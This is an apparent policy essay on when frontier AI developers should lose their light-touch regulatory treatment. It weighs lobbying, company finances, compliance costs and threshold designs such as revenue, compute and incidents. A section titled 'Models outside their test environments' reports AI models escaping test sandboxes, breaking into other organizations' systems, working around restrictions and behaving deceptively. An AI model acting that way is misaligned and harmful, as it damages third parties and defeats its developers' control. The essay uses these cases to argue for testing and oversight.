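AI companies have sought an exemption through some of the same kinds of bills. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, reports that large AI companies and their trade associations asked the White House to override state laws. Large technology companies then lobbied for the moratorium that the Senate removed from the 2025 budget bill. Some smaller AI companies also complained about the cost of following different state laws. Alvarez, who opposes the moratorium, concedes that those complaints may be partly valid but argues that the largest companies would gain at least as much.

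In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered putting AI preemption into the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out. The previous year's defense bill had extended the spaceflight learning period. Renewing an exemption in a large bill may be easier than creating one, because a renewal only continues what companies and states are used to. If the ten-year moratorium had passed, its supporters might have found it easier to extend it for another ten years.

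Supporters of preemption often cite the internet tax ban as a model. Alvarez replies that the ban covered one well-defined activity and included a sunset clause, whereas the AI moratorium would have covered almost any computational tool. She is right about the scope, but the sunset clause is weak reassurance, since Congress extended the ban eight times and then made it permanent.

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the AI industry was much less united than reactor owners and spaceflight companies were in defending their exemptions. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group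 that supports AI safeguards.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms and that groups favoring safety rules did well. Transformer also thought that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for siding with the industry. They do suggest that $100 million in campaign spending is not enough to deter Congress from regulating AI, and Transformer considered strong legislation much more likely than before.

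Lobbying could still stop federal regulation of frontier AI. Developers are free of federal safety rules because Congress hasn't written any, not because it passed a law exempting them. Their freedom has no expiry date and needs no renewal, which makes it closer to Section 230 than to the nuclear liability cap. Supporters of regulation have to get a bill through both houses and past the president, while opponents need to block it at only one of those points. The states are the main obstacle for the companies because they can regulate without waiting for Congress, which is presumably why the companies have put so much effort into federal preemption of state laws.

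## Is frontier AI still an infant industry?

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion. That broke the IPO record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put its closing market value that day at about $1.75 trillion, roughly a third of Apple's.

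It is hard to call a company of that size an infant, but we can learn little from its share price about whether the technology has stabilized or whether anyone knows how to control it.

### Large companies, uneven finances

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times its revenue a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

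| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47 percent | About 50 percent |
| Operating loss | $567 million | At least $10.9 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | About $1.09 |

Anthropic was close to breaking even on its operations. Its costs included $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of that came from its convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it might have to hand over, and it had to record that increase as a paper loss.

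OpenAI's losses reflect real spending. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) puts them at $10.9 billion for one quarter, and three weeks later Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) puts them at $13.5 billion for the same quarter. The two figures may leave out different costs, but on either one, OpenAI spends more than two dollars for each dollar it takes in.

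Its sales have also stalled. OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent less than it had hoped. Annualized revenue estimates a year's sales from recent sales, and OpenAI's method gives a higher figure than multiplying its last quarter by four. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how AI shares fell when the $50 billion figure first came out in October, $20 billion below what the company had told investors a month before. OpenAI has more revenue than most countries' largest firms, but its spokesman made an infant-industry claim when he told The Wall Street Journal that the company was "still in the very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential.

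Losses don't prove that a company is immature. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models and $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Its existing products were very profitable, and it chose to spend the proceeds on the next ones. That choice isn't entirely voluntary, however, because customers would presumably leave a developer that stopped improving its models.

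The larger weakness is that Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay. Its commitments total about $895 billion, mostly for computing, with $70 billion due within twelve months, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four more quarters like the last one would bring in $68 billion, but many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. However, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale.

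A frontier AI developer could still fail, and OpenAI is closer to failing than Anthropic. But the threat comes from customers and computing bills. Whether OpenAI can meet Mill's condition depends far more on what it pays for data centers than on any safety rule now in force.

### Competition

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Five American developers signed the September accord, and two of them, Google and Meta, were very large companies before they built frontier models.

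The leaders also keep changing places. Industry blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because customers disliked several of its models. OpenAI struggled in the fourth quarter, when GPT-6.2 sold poorly. Competition has also started to lower prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, or a little over 3 percent, compared with the second quarter.

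Competition among the handful of frontier AI companies is healthy, but it would be very hard for another to join them. Even Anthropic has to rent much of its computing power, some of it from competitors. It has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business.

The best commercial argument for continuing light-touch regulation is that Chinese developers are close behind American ones. If a rule delayed every American developer by two months and didn't delay Chinese developers, a lead of 6 to 12 months would shrink to between 4 and 10. This would happen only once, unless the rule also slowed each later generation of models. The lead would shrink less if Chinese developers rely partly on learning from American models, since they would have to wait for those models too.

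### What compliance costs companies of this size

The estimates that Stout cites don't cover frontier AI laws. Without a direct estimate, we can still ask how high the cost would have to be to matter.

If a developer hired 200 people at $500,000 each to write safety frameworks, run the required tests and report incidents, it would spend $100 million a year. That is about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate and 0.25 percent of OpenAI's. Compliance would have to cost Anthropic $680 million a year to reach 1 percent. The maximum fine for a first violation in California or New York is $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

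Delay could cost much more than paperwork. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent, launching it six weeks late would cost the company nearly $800 million, about eight times the cost of the 200 employees. Supporters of a light touch therefore have a stronger case against a law that requires approval before release than against one that requires reports, even if both apply to the same few companies.

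The extra cost of a rule also depends on what a developer already does. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have employee-like access to its systems. A law requiring them would cost Anthropic little, but might be expensive for a competitor that has none. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support such a law, whatever other reasons it has.

### A technology that has not settled

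In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now did most of the programming at the largest developers. He reported similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

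The pace of releases supports Amodei, though he has an interest in making his products sound impressive. In January 2026, Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By October, Mowshowitz was reviewing customers' complaints about Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 in June to GPT-6.2 by the end of November. Version numbers don't measure ability, and GPT-6.2's weak sales suggest that customers may not pay more for a newer model. But if an official had begun writing a detailed rule about a particular model in January, that model would probably have been replaced several times before the rule was finished.

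Costs are also falling relative to revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while the cost of serving its customers was 2.35 times as high. That cost fell from about 88 cents per dollar of sales to about 15 cents. This isn't quite the learning curve of the bicycle example, because a dollar of sales is not a fixed amount of work, and customers may have moved to more expensive models. But it is still a sign that costs are far from levelling off.

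In Melitz's calculation, help for an industry ends when learning ends. That would be a poor test for frontier AI, because the learning may speed up as the industry ages. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that its business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If the plan works, the technology will be changing faster in a few years than it is now, and a government that promised to regulate once the technology settled down might never have to do so.

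The newness of frontier AI is a good argument for rules that officials can revise and that aren't full of technical detail. It can't by itself justify a temporary exemption, because nobody can say when this reason is likely to stop applying.

### Models outside their test environments

In 2026, developers learned how little control they had over their models. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

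The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. It encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, which the company had initially missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did in each test, but overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. The incident took place in January, and no one at the company noticed it until August, when Anthropic found the gap while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude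 review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found nothing else as serious.

The incidents at the two companies reveal different weaknesses. All four of Anthropic's took place in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they had set up the test wrongly and the connection was real. People already know how to disconnect a computer from the internet, so a more careful company could have prevented these incidents. OpenAI's models, by contrast, found their own way out of an environment that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses two problems that more careful setup won't fix: misalignment in training, meaning that the models had learned to pursue goals their developers did not intend, and difficult tasks that left the models no safe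 way to stop.

The incidents at both companies happened during testing, before any sale, which is strong evidence that a rule that begins at release would start too late. They are weak evidence that the public products are unsafe, because Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking that come with its public models, as is usual in such tests.

Later reports suggest that smaller failures are common. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw or worked around a restriction to get data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said that the effects were minimal and the behavior much less serious than the earlier break-ins, but it suspended live internet access for all its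 internal evaluations. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is alarming but hard to interpret, because a blocked attempt to open a web page and a break-in at another company could each count as one incident.

According to Moon's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said that models from both companies had behaved deceptively and taken harmful actions in its tests. The institute also reported an incident of its own while testing Claude Mythos 5. Evidently, independent evaluators can also struggle to contain the models they test.

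One encouraging part of this record is that Anthropic looked for its own incidents after OpenAI disclosed one. Amodei thinks companies often learn from one another like this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that they copy one another's published safety methods, and that they adopt good practices when job candidates turn them down for a competitor that already has them. But in July, Anthropic learned from OpenAI only because OpenAI chose to publish what it had found.

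### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

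A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay shows that Anthropic will slow down on its own to some extent. By delaying, the company also admitted, against its commercial interest and just after selling shares, that its safety methods were not good enough for the next model.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" when competitors are only months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of just two to three days, according to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The two judgments are compatible, because a delay can set one company back significantly while hardly slowing the industry. Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing, and its competitors have not stopped.

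### Too early for rules, or too dangerous without them?

People draw opposite conclusions about regulation from the immaturity of AI safety methods. The American Action Forum and ICLE would say that if developers can't reliably contain their models, officials can't write a sensible rule for how to do it. Officials might require a method that turns out not to work, and companies would spend time on it instead of looking for a better one. Critics of the light touch answer that an industry that can't control its product needs rules more than any other.

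Both are right about part of the problem. A rule is worth having if

share of the harm it prevents × expected harm > cost of the rule.

Suppose that each year runaway AI agents would do $1 billion of harm and a rule to prevent it would cost $100 million. The rule must prevent at least 10 percent of the harm to justify its cost. If safety methods are so poor that it would prevent only 5 percent, waiting is better. But poor methods also make accidents more likely. If they raise the expected harm to $4 billion, preventing 5 percent of it is worth $200 million, twice what the rule costs. Because immature safety methods reduce the share of harm a rule can prevent but increase the expected harm, immaturity alone doesn't determine whether to wait.

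The case for waiting also depends on the kind of rule. If nobody knew which bicycle brake was best, it would be a mistake to require one design, but useful to require makers to test how quickly their bicycles stop and to report crashes. The case for waiting is therefore strong against rules that prescribe a technique, but much weaker against testing and reporting requirements, which would help supply the missing knowledge.

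Amodei takes roughly this position. He thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. But he wants binding law now, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. His case depends on his belief that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

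Lifland does not believe that developers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI that far surpasses people. He thinks reducing the risk to a very small level would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. His view also casts doubt on Gan's policy of a single extra year of safety work, which succeeds only if that work is far more productive than Lifland expects.

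If Lifland is right, waiting for safety methods to mature before regulating would mean years without rules during the most dangerous period. The wait might be short if Amodei is right, but he wants laws in the meantime anyway. Neither view supports exempting developers until they have learned to control their models. Someone who thinks the danger is small can still defend the exemption, but after 2026 they have to explain why break-ins at other organizations don't suggest that worse incidents will follow.

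### What has matured

The leading developers are mature in the sense that matters most for regulation, because they can easily afford to test their models and report what goes wrong. Not all of them can sustain themselves financially yet, and OpenAI in particular may not survive in its present form without much more outside funding. The technology is still changing quickly and may never settle the way bicycles or steel rails did.

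The industry's knowledge of how to keep models under control is its least mature part. This is also the only form of immaturity here that puts people outside the industry at risk, so it is a reason to end the exemption sooner, at least for testing and reporting. The remaining infants, in Hamilton's sense, are the start-ups, and the existing frontier laws already do not apply to most of them.

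## Which measurements should end the hands-off period?

The Mill–Bastable test, restated for regulation, sets three conditions for ending the hands-off period. Developers must be able to bear the rules, the external harm the rules would prevent must outweigh the benefit of waiting longer, and the government must be able to write and enforce competent rules.

Only comparing the harm with the benefit of waiting shows whether the country needs a rule at all. If a worthwhile rule is too expensive for a small developer, the government can pay part of the cost. If officials aren't ready for a detailed rule, they can start with a simple one. If the government had to be fully ready before it could regulate, it could prolong the hands-off period just by failing to prepare.

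Nobody can measure these conditions directly, so laws rely on proxies, such as revenue for the ability to pay. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what is measurable. A bad proxy may end a developer's exemption too early, before its models are dangerous, or too late.

| Measurement | Who would measure it | How a developer could game it | Likelier error |
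|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Company accountants | Delay sales, or build models without selling them | Too late |
| Training compute | The developer, from its own records | Use methods that the count leaves out | Either |
| Dangerous-capability results | The developer, a government agency or outside evaluators | Test weakly or not at all | Too late |
| Number of users | The developer | Sell through other companies' products | Either |
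| Serious incidents | The developer, victims and a government agency | Avoid looking for them | Too late |
| Availability of insurance | Insurers and their regulators | Buy a policy that excludes the worst losses | Either |
| Readiness of auditors and test standards | A government agency | Hire away the experts, or lobby against the agency's budget | Too late |

The number of users is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that involved no customers. A user count is more useful for estimating how many people would suffer if a popular model failed.

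Whether a developer can get insurance is an ambiguous measure, because either answer is a reason to end its exemption. If insurers will cover the developer, it can probably bear liability for its accidents, and if they refuse, victims may have to bear the losses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that insurers who want to exclude AI harms often have to wait for government approval, while others sell special AI policies. It predicts that insurance will work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. The price of a policy could still indicate how likely an insurer thinks an accident is. If an insurer charged $20 million a year to cover a $1 billion accident, it would presumably put the chance of that accident below 2 percent a year.

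### Revenue of $500 million

California's SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). Illinois uses the same revenue figure, as does the Great American AI Act, a House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

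The figure came from political bargaining. A California Assembly committee first added a $100 million threshold to spare smaller start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million in response to opponents, according to a second California Assembly analysis. Anthropic's proposed revenue threshold also rose. In July 2025 the company suggested covering developers with $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending, as PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reported. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) set the revenue figure at $500 million.

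Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, written from a free-market viewpoint, credits SB 53's thresholds with giving the law a clear and narrow scope for now. *More on SB 53*, a critical essay from before the law passed, objects that the $500 million revenue threshold counts revenue unrelated to AI. About 9,100 American companies had sales that large in 2024. A bank of that size would face the full duties if it trained its own frontier model, but the essay concedes that a bank would almost certainly license someone else's.

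Its better objection is that a model isn't safer just because a small start-up trained it. California's legislators partly conceded this when they wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

The essay also warns that the duties begin all at once when a company's revenue crosses the $500 million threshold. If they cost $10 million a year, a company with $499 million in revenue would lose money by selling another $2 million of services. That would matter in a slow-growing industry, but Anthropic recently took in $500 million about every three days. For fast-growing companies, the delay in measurement is a bigger problem. Because California uses the previous year's revenue, a developer that took in $300 million in 2026 and $3.6 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

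A revenue threshold also misses laboratories that don't sell anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that doesn't prioritize releasing products. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) instead offers a sample law that covers any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Spending usually comes before sales, and legislators can follow it more easily than technical details. Anthropic now proposes covering developers that pass either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, if they also build models above a compute threshold.

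### Training compute of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. The EU's is 10^25, and California's is 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that pace, a developer that had just reached the EU's threshold would reach California's in about 20 months.

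The main advantage of measuring compute is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, when there is no model to test. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when larger training runs drove progress, officials could track chips and energy to roughly predict what the next model could do.

That prediction has become less reliable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the longer it runs on a question, along with a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, although it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds all count training compute and that none creates duties based on the compute used to run a model. A developer can therefore stay below a threshold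 by training a smaller model and running it longer on each question. It can also stay below one by fine-tuning a small model or reusing parts of older ones.

How to count training compute is disputed. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or failed training runs that had to be restarted. California settled one such question by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no regime has an independent technical way to check the number a developer reports.

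Sources also disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says it is supposed to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Anthropic notes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall as methods improve, which would be a reason to lower the threshold. The largest models can keep growing while dangerous models take less compute to train. In that case, raising the threshold to keep up with the largest models will miss a growing number of smaller dangerous ones, while lowering it to catch those will cover a growing number of companies.

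The Carnegie Endowment gave an early example of such a miss in October 2025. DeepSeek's latest models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", meaning that a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy.

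In the EU, the Commission can partly remedy this by designating a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* explains. California legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation, so from 2027 a state agency will recommend changes each year but cannot make them. Given these weaknesses, regulators can reasonably use compute to choose which developers to test, but it is a poor measure of which ones are dangerous.

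### Fifty casualties or $1 billion in damage

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must assess this risk in advance, so California does not have to wait for a disaster. But if a legislature used the same thresholds to decide when to end the hands-off period, it would regulate only after a disaster of that size had happened.

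California's definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" comes closer to that mistake. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but covers loss of control or theft of model weights only if somebody is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except during an evaluation designed to produce that behavior. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, caused no known damage near $1 billion and began in a test. It probably wasn't reportable under most of this definition, and OpenAI could have disputed whether the rest applied.

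The House draft is broader in two ways, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It doesn't require actual harm for an incident to be reportable, and it drops the words "single incident" from its definition of catastrophic risk. But it leaves out models that deceive their developers. Anthropic's proposal would make any theft of a covered model's weights reportable, even if no one is hurt.

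Counting smaller incidents would give an earlier warning, but it would also reward companies for not looking for them. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it went back through its records. A developer that never searched its records would appear safer. Officials could avoid this by requiring a review after a single confirmed intrusion into an outsider's systems, and by penalizing developers for failing to search rather than for what they find.

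### Test results and the people who check them

Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring the danger. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only to developers of models shown to be dangerous, developers would have an incentive not to investigate whether their models are dangerous. That is a good reason not to rely on test results alone. The incentive is much less of a problem if a developer's size or compute already obliges it to undergo tests.

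Developers also shouldn't set their own pass mark, as SB 53 now allows them to. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the top three developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises within two years.

The tests need competent people to run them, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not exist yet. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether the rules should wait for one. Illinois set a date of 2028, which gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

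OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes that CAISI, the federal testing center, start evaluating the most capable models before release once it has enough expertise and staff. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, developers could release their models without penalty. OpenAI is right that an overloaded agency could delay useful products for months. But OpenAI doesn't specify who decides when CAISI is ready or by what standard. Congress could postpone the evaluations indefinitely by underfunding CAISI, without voting to postpone them.

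ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) avoids this by having the government examine developers from the start. Private auditors would take over some of the work in an area only after an official certified, against fixed criteria, that there were enough accredited auditors. If there were never enough, the government would continue alone. The plan depends on the government hiring enough experts, but a shortage of private auditors would not delay the rules.

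Officials could check whether auditors are ready by having a separate auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends as a way to inspect quality. If two teams independently reviewed ten developers and disagreed about five, the method would not be ready to decide a developer's legal status. Officials would also have to prevent developers from picking the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

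The auditing market may never mature without a rule, because few people will train as auditors if no company has to hire one. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, suggest a way to start before everything is ready. Regulators would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping their systems safe and secure, and would watch closely how they did it. More specific rules would follow as officials learned. This assumes that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty, which is more realistic for Google than for a company with 20 employees. The exemption could then end earlier, and readiness would determine how detailed the rules are.

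### How countries and new public companies graduate

The United Nations keeps a list of least developed countries, which receive trade preferences and special aid. Every three years, a committee of independent experts compares each country's income per person, its health and education, and its economic and environmental vulnerability with published thresholds. A country normally qualifies to leave the list if it meets two of the three criteria at two successive reviews. It can also qualify with a high enough income alone. After the UN approves, the country usually has three years to prepare for losing its benefits.

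In the 2024 review of the UN's list of least developed countries, a country could qualify to join with an income of up to $1,088 a person but needed at least $1,306 to meet the income criterion for leaving. The gap keeps a country from moving on and off the list whenever its income changes slightly. An AI law could include a similar gap by covering a developer once its revenue passed $500 million and releasing it only if revenue fell below $400 million.

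Requiring two successive results reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. Suppose a test wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models and flags 80 percent of dangerous ones. If officials act only after two independent positive results, they wrongly flag 1 percent of safe models, but the share of dangerous models they miss rises from 20 to 36 percent. Requiring two readings is sensible for revenue, which can jump in one good quarter. For a dangerous capability, one positive result should be enough to require precautions while testers repeat the test.

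The UN's timetable would also be far too slow. It requires two reviews three years apart, then three years of preparation. Over those six years, training compute that doubles every six months would grow about 4,000-fold. The UN can postpone a graduation further, as it did for the Maldives after the tsunami of December 2004 struck within days of the General Assembly's decision. The Maldives did not leave the list until 2011. Only eight countries graduated between the list's creation in 1971 and the end of 2024.

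American securities law has a faster system. In the JOBS Act of 2012, Congress created the status of "emerging growth company" to make it easier for young companies to sell shares to the public. Among other benefits, these companies don't have to hire an outside auditor to report on their internal financial controls. A company loses the status when the first of these things happens:

- Its annual revenue reaches a limit, which was $1 billion in 2012 and which regulators raised to $1.235 billion in 2022 for inflation.
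- It reaches the end of the fiscal year after the fifth anniversary of its first public share sale.
- It has issued more than $1 billion of nonconvertible debt in three years.
- It becomes a "large accelerated filer", which under the 2012 rules meant, among other things, that outside investors held at least $700 million of its shares.

The company cannot regain the status, and no committee has to agree that it has matured. The five-year limit also ends the exemption of a company that never grows, whereas under the 1890 tinplate test a successful industry could keep its tariff. A comparable AI law could end a developer's exemption at $500 million in revenue, at $1 billion in research spending, after a dangerous test result, or five years after its first model above 10^25 FLOP, whichever came first.

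### One company at a time, or the whole industry?

Officials should measure ability to pay separately for each company because it varies. A rule that depends on the government's readiness can start on a single date because that readiness is the same for everyone. Illinois combines the two approaches by starting a developer's audit duty on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

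Ending the hands-off period one company at a time protects newcomers and lets a new regulator begin with a handful of developers. But a company just above the threshold has to compete with one just below it that may be taking the same risks at lower cost.

Dangerous capabilities are a stronger reason to act on the whole industry. If Amodei is right that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, a dangerous result for one model is evidence about what its competitors will soon build. Suppose officials review each developer every January, and one developer's model becomes dangerous in February and a competitor's in May. The competitor would not face the strict rules for eight months. If the February result instead required every developer of similar size to have its newest models tested immediately, officials could find the competitor's model as soon as it became dangerous.

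It would be unfair to impose every strict duty on a careful developer because a careless one had an accident. A good compromise is to test all of a developer's close competitors when it has a dangerous result, and to base each competitor's further duties on its own result.

### Three invented developers

Suppose Alder is a large incumbent, Birch is a small company with a highly capable model, and Cedar is a Canadian laboratory that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. All three offer their models to people in California.

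| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $40 billion | $30 million | $150 million |
| Spending on AI research and development | $15 billion | $90 million | $700 million |
| Part of that spending that went on training | $8 billion | $40 million | $300 million |
| Compute used for its largest model | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Dangerous hacking ability | Yes | Yes | Only after outsiders modify the model |

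The next table shows which triggers cover each developer. SB 53 and the House draft both place lighter duties on a wider group of "frontier developers", though the draft includes only those with some revenue.

| Trigger | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California, full duties: 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Yes | No | No |
| California, lighter duties: 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes |
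| House draft, lighter duties: 10^26 FLOP and $50 million in revenue | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic: 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Yes | No | No |
| ARI: 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training spending | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: $1 billion in research spending | Yes | No | No |
| Dangerous result in a test of the model as released | Yes | Yes | No |
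| An actual disaster with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

Every trigger except an actual disaster covers Alder, which can easily afford the duties. Birch's model is just as good at hacking, but only the European threshold and the capability test cover it. If a thorough test costs $2 million, that is 0.005 percent of Alder's revenue but nearly 7 percent of Birch's, which is a reason to spare Birch the expense. But if Birch's model has a 1 percent chance each year of enabling a $1 billion attack, the expected harm is $10 million a year. A test that led Birch to remove half of that risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year for $2 million. The test would be worth its cost to the country, but Birch can't easily afford it, so the government should require it and pay for it.

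Cedar avoids California's full duties only because its revenue is low. Its location doesn't exempt it, because the state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt it either. *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes an earlier version of the bill, says that the transparency and reporting duties apply equally to large developers whether or not they publish their models.

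For Cedar, the timing of the test matters most. Once people have downloaded the weights, neither Cedar nor the government can take them back, so ending the exemption after an incident or a late test result would be too late. Testers would have to try modifying the model themselves before Cedar published it, because it becomes dangerous only after modification.

A trigger based on damage would also depend on whether officials counted attacks separately or together. Suppose criminals use Birch's model in four unrelated attacks that each destroy $300 million of property. The total is $1.2 billion, but no single attack reaches $1 billion. Birch would stay exempt if the trigger had California's "single incident" condition, but might lose its exemption without that condition.

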